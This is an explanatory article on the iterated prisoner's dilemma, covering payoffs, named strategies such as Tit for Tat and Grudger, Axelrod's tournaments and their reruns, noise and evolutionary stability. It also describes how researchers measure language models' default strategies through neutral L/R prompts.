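# Default strategies of language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

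## What is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and which strategies have names?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In each round they choose simultaneously, without consulting each other, and their two moves determine how many points each gets. Defecting earns a player more points in that round whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting. Social scientists and biologists use the game to study how cooperation can arise among self-interested parties. More recently, researchers have also given it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see which strategies they play.

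The one-round version came before the iterated one. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each leniency for testifying against the other. In this story, cooperating means cooperating with the other prisoner by staying silent, not helping the prosecutor.

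### The payoffs of a single round

The four payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gives them the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which have since become standard.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
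|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get R = 3, the other gets 3 | You get S = 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get T = 5, the other gets 0 | You get P = 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting (D) earns you 5 points and cooperating (C) earns you 3. If the other player defects, D earns you 1 and C earns you 0. D is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates C. You can work this out from your own payoffs, without guessing what the other player will do. But the other player can reason the same way, and then you both defect and get 1 point each, when you would have got 3 each if you had both cooperated.

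A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round. A player who switches alone from D to C drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to D goes from 3 points to 5.

Other numbers would also work if they met two conditions. The first is T > R > P > S, and each of its three inequalities excludes a different game. If R were higher than T, the best reply to a cooperator would be to cooperate. If S were higher than P, the best reply to a defector would be to cooperate. If P were higher than R, two defectors would be better off than two cooperators.

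The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game is repeated. It ensures that players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. At the standard values, a player who takes turns gets 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, while steady cooperation earns 6 over the same two rounds. If T were 7, taking turns would earn 7 points every two rounds, and it would no longer be clear what "cooperation" should mean in this game.

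### Why the end of the game matters

When the game is repeated, players can respond to each other's earlier moves, so defecting now may reduce a player's payoff later. How much this matters depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that a game will last exactly ten rounds. In round 10 there is no later round to affect, so each does best to defect. Both can foresee this in round 9, and since nothing they do then will change what happens in round 10, they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and if both players follow it, they end with 10 points each instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument also works without an exact length if the players share knowledge of some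 upper limit on the number of rounds.

The argument for defecting from the first round onwards depends on strong assumptions about what the players believe. Each must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also go on believing it after, say, eight rounds of mutual cooperation, which rational players were never supposed to produce. Defecting in the final round requires none of these beliefs, only that D has the higher payoff there. If the assumptions about beliefs are relaxed a little, the result changes. In 1982, in work summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperation until close to the end can be an equilibrium if a player thinks the opponent may be following a simple rule of reciprocity. In practice, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with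 no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

If players don't know which round will be the last, the induction has no starting point. When the continuation probability (the chance that another round follows) is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, but no round is certain to be the last. Against an opponent who answers a single defection by defecting forever, a player who defects gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses at least 2 in every later round (1 at best instead of 3). Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected total if the game is likely enough to continue.

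Some papers give the probability that the game stops after each round, rather than the probability that it continues. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping probability of 0.01, which is equivalent to a continuation probability of 0.99, or 100 rounds on average.

When players don't know which round will be the last, they can sustain cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, but always defecting is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with someone who defects regardless only loses points. Under the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, equilibria exist with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all, provided the expected future is long enough. Equilibrium theory therefore doesn't single out one right way to play, and much of the research on the game has consisted of trying particular strategies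 against each other.

### Strategies and how to write them down

A strategy specifies a move for every history that could arise. Even a two-round game has 32 deterministic strategies, because a player needs a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of round 1. A three-round game has more than two million.

Researchers therefore often study only memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, in the order (first round; after CC, CD, DC, DD). The player's own move comes first in each pair, so CD means "I cooperated and the other defected", and DC means the reverse. A 1 means the player is certain to cooperate, and a 0 means the player is certain to defect.

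| Strategy | Other names | Notation | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | ALLC | (1;1,1,1,1) | Cooperates whatever happens |
| Always Defect | ALLD | (0;0,0,0,0) | Defects whatever happens |
| Tit for Tat | TFT | (1;1,0,1,0) | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | STFT | (0;1,0,1,0) | Defects first, then copies the opponent's last move |
| Generous Tit for Tat | GTFT | (1;1,q,1,q) | Tit for Tat, but cooperates with probability q after a defection |
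| Grudger | Grim Trigger, GRIM, Friedman | (1;1,0,0,0) | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for ever |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | WSLS, Pavlov | (1;1,0,0,1) | Repeats its move after T or R, switches after P or S |
| Forgiver | Firm but Fair | (1;1,0,1,1) | Defects only in the round after it was exploited |

Pal and colleagues list all of these except Suspicious Tit for Tat, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The name Grudger is used in the *overview of strategies* in the documentation for the Axelrod library, a free collection of tournament software. Most papers call this strategy GRIM.

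All of the strategies except Always Defect and Suspicious Tit for Tat are nice, meaning that they are never the first to defect. In the notation, nice strategies have a 1 in the first two places. Two nice strategies that play each other cooperate for the whole game, so an observer can't tell them apart. They differ in the last three numbers, which affect play only after someone defects.

The memory-one form of Grudger cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated, so it defects after its own defection as well as its opponent's. This makes no difference if every move is carried out as intended. But in a game with noise, where a move sometimes flips by accident, one such defection by Grudger is enough to end cooperation.

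Generous Tit for Tat leaves q open. Pal and colleagues require only that it be positive and small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula, q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}, which comes to 1/3 at the standard payoffs. Each of the two terms is a limit on how generous one can be before the opponent profits from it. An opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points, and in the next round loses 3 with probability 1 − q. At q = 1/3 the gain and the expected loss are equal. An opponent who always defects earns 1 + 4q per round, which overtakes the 3 points of mutual cooperation once q exceeds 1/2. The first limit is the tighter one, so it sets the value. (Both sums leave aside the chance that the game ends before the next round.)

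A match between Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat shows why generosity is useful. In round 1, Tit for Tat cooperates and the suspicious player defects. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting for the rest of the game and each average 2.5 points per round. A generous player would eventually respond to a defection by cooperating, and both would cooperate from then on.

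### Two short matches

Let an opponent follow a script: it cooperates in every round except round 3, whatever the other player does.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C | | |
| Tit for Tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | 17 | 17 |
| Forgiver | C | C | C | D | C | C | 17 | 17 |
| Grudger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 21 | 11 |

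All three lose out in round 3 and retaliate in round 4. After that Grudger never returns to cooperation, while the other two do. Tit for Tat returns because the opponent cooperated in round 4. Forgiver returns because it was not exploited in round 4. The reasons differ, but the moves are identical, and a single isolated defection cannot separate these two strategies. A second defection in a row can:

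| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | D | C | C | | |
| Tit for Tat | C | C | C | D | D | C | 15 | 15 |
| Forgiver | C | C | C | D | C | C | 13 | 18 |
| Grudger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 17 | 12 |

Both players now defect in round 4. Tit for Tat then defects again in round 5, while Forgiver cooperates. Against an opponent who never stops defecting, Forgiver would keep cooperating every second round and get nothing for it each time. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift makes the same moves as Grudger in the first match and the same moves as Forgiver in the second, so telling the four strategies apart requires both matches.

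Grudger's scores are high here partly because the scripted opponent keeps cooperating after Grudger has stopped for good. Few real opponents would do that. If the opponent had responded by defecting, Grudger could have been stuck at 1 point a round.

### How a language model plays

A fixed strategy like those above takes only a few lines of code, but a language model takes in and produces text, so the experimenter has to put the game into words. Pal and colleagues, for example, told the model that it was interacting with another agent over several rounds and that each could choose L or R. They listed the points for each combination and defined the final reward as the total over all rounds. They then gave each side's choice and points from the previous round and asked for a single letter with no explanation. L stood for cooperation and R for defection. They chose neutral letters to avoid the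 game's usual wording.

One of the two ways to go on from there is to play an actual match. A program passes the moves back and forth, and the prompt grows with each round because the model has access to earlier rounds only if the prompt repeats them. Pal and colleagues did this for games of ten rounds. The drawback is that if both sides play nice strategies and cooperate throughout, every round is CC, and the model's replies to CD, DC and DD remain unknown.

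The second way is to ask for those replies directly. The researchers put each model in each of the five situations of the memory-one notation fifty times. The fraction of times it chose L in each situation gives the five probabilities. They repeated the questions because answers can vary even at settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic. A model that always chose L in the first round and after CC, and never otherwise, would match Grudger. This method covers all five situations, but the prompt may attribute to the model a move it would never have made. The model also sees only one round and cannot react to anything older, so the researchers ran another version that showed two rounds, which takes 21 situations instead of five.

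A model's default disposition is the strategy that its choices fit when the prompt gives the rules but no goal beyond points, no role and no strategic advice. The baseline prompt just described qualifies, but two of the study's variants, which add "Think about winning" or "Be a saint", do not. Some cases are less clear. For example, the baseline already defines the reward as total points, but Pal and colleagues treat the instruction to maximise one's own points as a separate condition. "Disposition" here means only a pattern in the answers, so a model whose answers fit Tit for Tat need not contain that rule in any identifiable form.

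A default also doesn't have to be a winning strategy. Tit for Tat finished first in both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, but a strategy's rank depends on which opponents it meets and how many copies of each there are. One can compute that rank from the payoffs without using a language model. A default is the strategy a particular model plays under a particular prompt, and measuring it doesn't require a tournament. The two may be causally linked, for instance if a model has learned from texts that praise Tit for Tat, but that would need separate evidence.

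## Which strategies won Axelrod's tournaments?

Tit for Tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised at the end of the 1970s. He published the results in two papers in 1980 and discussed them again in his 1984 book. Both tournaments were round robins in which each program played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs, against every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average points per game, not by how many opponents they outscored.

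### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod recruited mostly people who had published on game theory. They worked in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology, and sent in fourteen programs. Every game lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each and two that always defected would get 200. Each pair played five games to reduce the effects of chance.

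For the second tournament, Axelrod also advertised in journals for users of small computers, and he received 62 programs from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. They could draw on the results of the first tournament when designing their programs (Axelrod 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). This time they didn't know how long a game would last. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, but Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. The games averaged 151 rounds, over which steady mutual cooperation earns each player 453 points.

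| First tournament (15 programs) | Points per game | Second tournament (63 programs) | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tit for Tat | 504.5 | 1. Tit for Tat | 434.73 |
| 2. Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 2. Champion | 433.88 |
| 3. Nydegger | 485.5 | 3. Borufsen | 431.77 |
| 7. Friedman (Grudger) | 473.4 | 52. Friedman (Grudger) | 380.49 |
| 14. Name withheld | 282.2 | 62. RANDOM | 237.22 |
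| 15. RANDOM | 276.3 | 63. Hotz | 220.50 |

Most programs in the table are listed under their authors' surnames. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, submitted Tit for Tat to both tournaments. The second tournament's rules allowed people to enter a program written by someone else, but only Rapoport entered Tit for Tat.

### How Tit for Tat came first without winning a match

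Tit for Tat can never finish a match with more points than its opponent. The difference between their scores changes only in rounds where one player defects and the other cooperates, when the defector gains 5 points on the cooperator. Tit for Tat defects whenever its opponent defected in the previous round, and only then, so by the end of the match it has defected as often as the opponent, or one time fewer if the opponent defected in the final round. It therefore either draws or loses by 5 points.

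In a game from the first tournament that Axelrod prints round by round, Johann Joss's program beat Tit for Tat, but both scored poorly. Joss's program was a version of Tit for Tat that defects 10 percent of the time after the opponent cooperates. The two programs cooperated until round 6, when Joss's program defected at random. Tit for Tat copied the defection, Joss's program copied that, and they took turns defecting until a second random defection in round 25 left them both defecting for the rest of the game. Joss's program won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout. Joss's program finished twelfth in the tournament.

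A round robin adds up points from all matches, so a player can lose narrowly to several opponents and still come first if it scores well against most. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of match scores. Tit for Tat got at least 595 points against ten of its fifteen opponents, counting its own copy, and no other program did so against more than nine.

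### What went wrong for Grudger

James Friedman, an economist, entered Grudger in both tournaments. In the first, it scored exactly the same as Tit for Tat against each of the eight nice programs (Axelrod also counted a program as nice if it defected first only in the last few rounds). The two strategies differed only against the other seven:

| Opponent | Tit for Tat's points | Grudger's points |
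|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp | 597 | 307 |
| Downing | 597 | 207 |
| Feld | 280 | 235 |
| Joss | 225 | 213 |
| Tullock | 279 | 263 |
| Name withheld | 359 | 489 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 598 |

Permanent retaliation raises a strategy's score against RANDOM, which cooperates half the time regardless of its opponent's moves. Grudger outscored Tit for Tat by a total of 287 points in the last two rows but scored 680 fewer in the first two.

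Leslie Downing's program estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose whatever would score best in the long run. Its initial estimates treated the opponent's moves as independent of its own, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat defected in response and cooperated again when Downing's program did, which raised the program's estimate of what cooperating would score. Grudger kept defecting after the first defection, so Downing's program had no reason to cooperate again. The two programs finished with 207 and 202 points, close to the 200 that each would have scored if both had defected throughout.

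Axelrod attributed Grudger's weakness to its lack of forgiveness. He also wrote that it scored lowest of all the nice programs in the first tournament, although in his own table Morton Davis's program scored 1.6 points lower. Grudger was the lowest-ranked nice program in the second tournament, where much of its shortfall came from its games against two opponents.

One was Tester, which David Gladstein designed to find opponents it could exploit. It defects in round 1, and if the opponent ever defects in return, it cooperates and plays Tit for Tat from then on. Tit for Tat retaliates in round 2 and both cooperate from round 3, so Tit for Tat scores 452 points in a game of average length. Grudger also retaliates in round 2 but never stops. It gets 5 points in each of rounds 2 and 3, while Tester is cooperating, and then 1 point a round for the rest of the game, for a total of 158.

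The other was Tranquilizer, by Craig Feathers, which cooperates for a dozen rounds or more before it occasionally defects. Grudger scored 205 points less against it than Tit for Tat did. Axelrod found that he could closely predict a program's overall score from its scores against five opponents, including these two. By his formula, Grudger's scores against Tester and Tranquilizer account for about 39 of the 54 points by which it trailed Tit for Tat.

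### The four properties

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". The evidence for these four properties is of uneven quality.

The evidence is strongest for niceness. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice and the other seven were not, with a gap of 71 points between the groups. In the second, fourteen of the top fifteen were nice, fourteen of the bottom fifteen were not, and the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. Nice programs benefited largely from playing each other. In the first tournament, each got about 600 points in eight of its fifteen games because its opponent was another nice program or its own copy. It could not have scored this well in so many games if few other programs had been nice.

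The case for retaliation comes mainly from the second tournament, where Tester and Tranquilizer exploited programs that were slow to retaliate. Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row. Tester doesn't defect twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never punished it, and scored 225 points less against it than Tit for Tat did.

Grudger provides the clearest evidence about forgiveness, since it is as nice and as quick to retaliate as Tit for Tat. Its results show that never forgiving lowers a strategy's score, but they don't show that Tit for Tat forgives the right amount. In the match with Joss's program, Tit for Tat did as much as its opponent to keep the exchange of defections going. Axelrod concluded that the entrants in the first tournament had generally forgiven too little.

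Clarity has the weakest support. Axelrod argues that opponents cooperate with Tit for Tat because they can easily recognise it and work out that exploiting it doesn't benefit them. Tester and Downing's program both settled into cooperation with it, but Axelrod didn't separately test whether clarity was the reason. In the second tournament, short programs did no better on average than long ones, and Grudger finished 52nd despite being very simple (Friedman's entry took nine program statements, against five for Tit for Tat).

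Axelrod also asked whether Tit for Tat would have won against a different mix of opponents. He recalculated the second tournament five times, each time multiplying the influence of one of the five opponents in his formula by five. In a sixth version, he did the same for the part of the scores that the formula left unexplained. Tit for Tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, behind Robert Leyland's program, which had finished 49th in the real one. Leyland's program begins by cooperating and then tests how much it can get away with. These results are decent evidence that Tit for Tat's win didn't depend on one type of opponent, but all six versions reuse the same 63 programs.

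### Would other rules have produced another winner?

Rapoport and colleagues argue that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament format, the way of scoring and the payoffs. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, had co-written the program that came sixth in the first tournament. He is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.)

To test the format, they divided the fifteen programs of the first tournament into three groups of five. Each group played a round robin, and the three winners met in a final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, using the original match scores. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 percent of these tournaments, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8 percent. Tit for Tat won 11.0 percent and Grudger 4.9 percent. Tit for Tat won its group more often than any other program, in 42.1 percent of cases, but it usually lost the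 final.

Very small differences decided those finals. Nice programs cooperate with each other almost to the end, so nearly all their scores are close to 600. The two most successful finalists both beat Tit for Tat by 600 to 595, the score a player gets by cooperating with it for 198 rounds and then defecting twice. This works only if the player knows when the game will end. Nobody knew that in the second tournament, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. The reanalysis also supports one of Axelrod's conclusions, because nice programs won 99.7 percent of the two-stage tournaments.

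Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents each outscored, since most sports count wins. Tit for Tat came last because it outscored none. Scott Feld's program outscored the most, twelve, but was eleventh on points. The group found no significant correlation between the rankings by wins and by points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45.

This shows that the choice of criterion matters a great deal, but it isn't a strong reason to prefer counting wins. Axelrod had told the entrants to maximise their points, although Rapoport and colleagues suspect that many wrote programs to beat individual opponents. A ranking by wins would reward Always Defect, which can never lose a match but gets little more than 1 point a round from opponents that retaliate.

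Their point about payoffs is partly conjecture. If a defector gained 200 points by exploiting a cooperator, who lost 200, while mutual cooperation earned only 1, a single defection could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation. They doubt that Tit for Tat would still come first, but they didn't run that tournament. They do cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

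### Running the second tournament again

The code for the first tournament no longer exists. The entrants' Fortran programs for the second survive, but the final code Axelrod used to run it does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made the old programs run on modern computers and connected them to the Axelrod library, so they could use the originals instead of rewriting them from descriptions. Axelrod had reported only four of the five game lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), and they inferred from the average length that the fifth was 156. They ran the whole tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices.

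Tit for Tat again came first and Roger Hotz's program last. Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points a round, almost exactly what Axelrod's original figure works out to per round. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, mostly by one to three places. The big change near the top was that Danny Champion's program fell from second to twelfth. An error in its code could carry a count of cooperative moves over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the error but couldn't establish whether it had affected the original result.

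Luck also mattered more than a single ranking can show. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the 25,000 runs and Otto Borufsen's program won about 31 percent, so Axelrod could easily have announced Borufsen as the winner with different random draws. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it has ways to escape mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time, and if so it starts defecting.

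Tit for Tat also benefited from cooperative opponents. Across the rerun tournaments, the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average. Its second victory was not independent of its first. Knight and colleagues point out that the entrants already knew Tit for Tat had won once, and that many designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate with strategies like it.

To test how much the result depended on the other entrants, Knight and colleagues took the 209 strategies in the Axelrod library that weren't in the original tournament and added them one at a time. Tit for Tat still won 177 times, and none of the newer strategies won. When they added every possible combination of two, three or four strategies, Tit for Tat won 72 percent of the tournaments with two additions, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

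Tit for Tat dropped to fourth when Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a tournament that Stewart and Plotkin had published in 2012. It finished behind Borufsen's program and two relatives of Tit for Tat that are more generous. When all 272 available strategies played each other, Borufsen's program ranked highest among Axelrod's original entrants, in 16th place.

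## Why does the ranking depend on the other entrants?

A strategy's score in a round robin is the sum of its scores against every opponent, so changing the opponents can reverse the order of two strategies even if neither strategy changes. Tit for Tat and Grudger illustrate this well because they often make the same moves. Their scores differ only against opponents that defect at some point and cooperate later.

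### A ten-round example

Suppose every match lasts ten rounds, with the standard payoffs. Tit for Tat and Grudger each score 30 points against any nice strategy, including each other, because both players cooperate in every round. They each score 9 against Always Defect, with 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

Against a random player, who tosses a coin before each move, Tit for Tat cooperates in round 1 and gets either 3 or 0 points, which averages 1.5. From round 2 it copies the random player's previous move, which is independent of the next one. The four outcomes are therefore equally likely and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Its expected total over the ten rounds is 1.5 + 9 × 2.25 = 21.75 points.

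Grudger also averages 1.5 points per round while it cooperates, but once it switches to defecting it gets either 5 or 1, an average of 3. It still cooperates in round k only if the random player cooperated in all k − 1 earlier rounds, which has a probability of 1/2^(k−1). Its expected total is 30 − 1.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512), or about 27.0.

Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat take turns defecting against each other, so Tit for Tat alternates between 0 and 5 points and finishes with 25. Against the same opponent, Grudger gets 0 in round 1 and 5 in round 2, when Suspicious Tit for Tat copies Grudger's opening cooperation. Both players then defect for the remaining eight rounds, and Grudger finishes with 13.

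| Opponent | Tit for Tat | Grudger | Grudger's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nice strategy | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Random player | 21.75 | 27.0 | +5.25 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 25 | 13 | −12 |

Since 12/5.25 is about 2.3, Grudger ranks ahead of Tit for Tat only if the field has more than about 2.3 random players for each Suspicious Tit for Tat. With two random players and one suspicious player, Tit for Tat leads 68.5 points to 67.0. A third random player puts Grudger ahead, 94.0 to 90.25. Adding any number of nice strategies and unconditional defectors would not change either lead.

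The threshold falls towards 2 as matches get longer. Over 200 rounds against a random player, the expected scores by the same reasoning are 449 points for Tit for Tat and 597 for Grudger. In Axelrod's first tournament, they scored 441 and 598 against RANDOM.

Permanent punishment generally gains points against opponents that sometimes cooperate regardless of what you do, and loses points against opponents that would return to cooperation if you did. Always Defect is as unresponsive as the random player, but it never cooperates, so punishing it permanently gains nothing.

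Because nice strategies tie with each other, a few opponents of other kinds can decide the order at the top. Un peu de math, mathematician Vincent Knight's website, has a rerun of Axelrod's first tournament with newly written versions of the programs. The top eight scored almost the same, and Tit for Tat came eighth. The new versions don't exactly match the lost originals, so the rerun doesn't refute Axelrod's result, but it suggests that fairly small differences between programs could have changed the winner.

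### Tit for Two Tats and the Southampton team

Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, and its rank has varied widely between tournaments. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, it would have won Axelrod's first tournament if someone had entered it. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, as the Axelrod library records, but it isn't among the top fifteen entrants that Knight and colleagues list from the original results. In Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament of 19 strategies, it came third on points, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*.

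In the ten-round example, Tit for Two Tats ignores the suspicious player's opening defection and both cooperate from round 2, so it gets 27 points where Tit for Tat gets 25. But against an opponent that defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates and gets only 15 points, while Tit for Tat again gets 25. The second tournament contained programs, such as Tester, that exploited slow retaliation. Tit for Two Tats does much better in a field where most of the lost points come from echoing defections.

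Entrants can also change the field deliberately. In a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and colluded to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top places (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*). A program that received this help would not have had this advantage if its author had entered it alone.

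### What happens when success changes the field?

A tournament normally has a fixed list of entrants. But in nature or in a market, successful strategies tend to become more common and unsuccessful ones tend to disappear, so each strategy's success changes which opponents it meets next. Axelrod wanted to know how a cooperative strategy could get started among uncooperative ones, which strategies would thrive in a mixed population, and when an established strategy could resist invaders.

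In a small example of selection, a population starts with equal shares of Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat, and everyone plays ten rounds against everyone. Each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its average score.

| Generation | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
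| 10 | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| 15 | 14% | 5% | 81% |

Always Defect scores best in the first generation, with an average of 24.7 points against 23 for Tit for Tat and 20 for Always Cooperate. Most of its points come from exploiting the unconditional cooperators, who then become rarer. By generation 4 it scores less than Tit for Tat, and soon afterwards its share begins to shrink. A single tournament held at the start would have named Always Defect the winner. (Grudger would do exactly as well as Tit for Tat in this population, since nobody in it returns to cooperation after defecting.)

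Axelrod ran a simulation of this kind with the programs from his tournament and called it ecological. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how to track changes in the population by repeating the steps. A handful of strategies, all nice, came to dominate. Programs that didn't retaliate lost ground to exploiters, and the exploiters then declined as their victims disappeared. The simulation introduced no new strategies, so it shows which existing programs survive together but doesn't test whether something else could displace them.

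In a population of Always Defect, a lone Tit for Tat player dies out because it gets 9 points per match, while the others get 10 when they play each other. A small group of Tit for Tat players can succeed if they meet each other often enough, because each gets 30 points from those matches. If a share p of their matches is with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p) points per match, which exceeds 10 when p is greater than 1/21, or just under 5 percent.

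### Can any strategy resist every invader?

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum stated their conclusion in the title of a 1987 paper, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. A pure strategy is one that never leaves its move to chance. Lorberbaum extended the conclusion to strategies in general in 1994. Both results apply to games in which the future matters enough; if another round is very unlikely, always defecting is hard to improve on.

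Suppose a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players and a few Tit for Two Tats players join a population of Tit for Tat players. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats score 30 points against each other and against their own copies. But Tit for Two Tats scores 27 against each suspicious player and Tit for Tat only 25, so Tit for Two Tats has the higher average and spreads, even though neither newcomer beats Tit for Tat in a match.

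The same difficulty affects other strategies. A newcomer can follow the pattern that members of an established population follow with each other, but plan a different response to anyone who departs from it. The two plans score the same until a third type departs from the pattern. Which plan is better then depends on how the third type reacts, and no plan is best against every possible reaction.

In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), which connects the theory with computer simulations, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen argue that every Nash equilibrium can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants. In the three-strategy population above, once the defectors have gone, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate both get 30 points from every match, so the share of Always Cooperate can drift upwards by chance. If it passes 4/9, a newly arrived defector averages more than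 30 points and defection spreads again.

Even when strategies are unstable, some can be more common than others over time. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, treated the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome as genes and let them evolve. The population moved towards either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and how much the players remembered. So which strategies last depends on the conditions under which new ones arrive, as well as on the strategies themselves.

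### What accidental defections do

Everything so far assumes that players make the moves they intend. When noise changes some moves, two Tit for Tat players can't cooperate for long. After one defects by accident, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until there is another accident. If that accident turns a defection into cooperation, both cooperate again. If it turns cooperation into a defection, both defect until a further accident starts them alternating again.

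When two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, in the long run they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half taking turns defecting, and a quarter in mutual defection. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose each move by coin toss. Making accidents rarer doesn't improve this average, because both the good and the bad phases then last longer. It helps only if the game ends before the first accident or soon after it.

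A pair of Grudgers does even worse. If each move has a 1 percent chance of flipping, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the chance of getting through 200 rounds without one is under 2 percent. After that, both settle into defection and each scores little more than 1 point a round.

Generous Tit for Tat repairs the damage by sometimes cooperating after a defection. At the standard payoffs, it can cooperate after up to one in three defections (q = 1/3) without making defection profitable for the opponent. If the temptation payoff T were 4 instead of 5, the limit would rise to 2/3.

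At q = 1/3, an accidental defection between two generous players leads to two more defections on average before both cooperate again. With 1 percent noise, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two Tit for Tat players. But against an opponent who always defects, a generous player averages only 0.67 points a round and the opponent 2.33, while Tit for Tat gets close to 1. Generosity therefore works well when many entrants reciprocate but make mistakes, and poorly when most entrants are defectors.

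Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied these trade-offs in evolving populations. Their 1992 paper *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* made the case for Generous Tit for Tat, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes as more stable than strict Tit for Tat under noise because forgiveness stops chains of retaliation. In 1993 they argued that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can outperform Tit for Tat. If one of two players using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift defects by accident, both defect in the next round, get the low payoff P, and switch back to cooperation. But after an accidental defection against Always Cooperate, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift gets 5 points and keeps defecting, which stops unconditional cooperators from building up and attracting defectors.

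*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* adds that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift resists invasion by defectors, but this is doubtful at the standard payoffs. Against Always Defect, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector alternately gets 5 and 1, for a total of 30 points over ten rounds. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players also get 30 each, so a defector entering their population is at no disadvantage. The claim is safer when R is above the midpoint of P and T.

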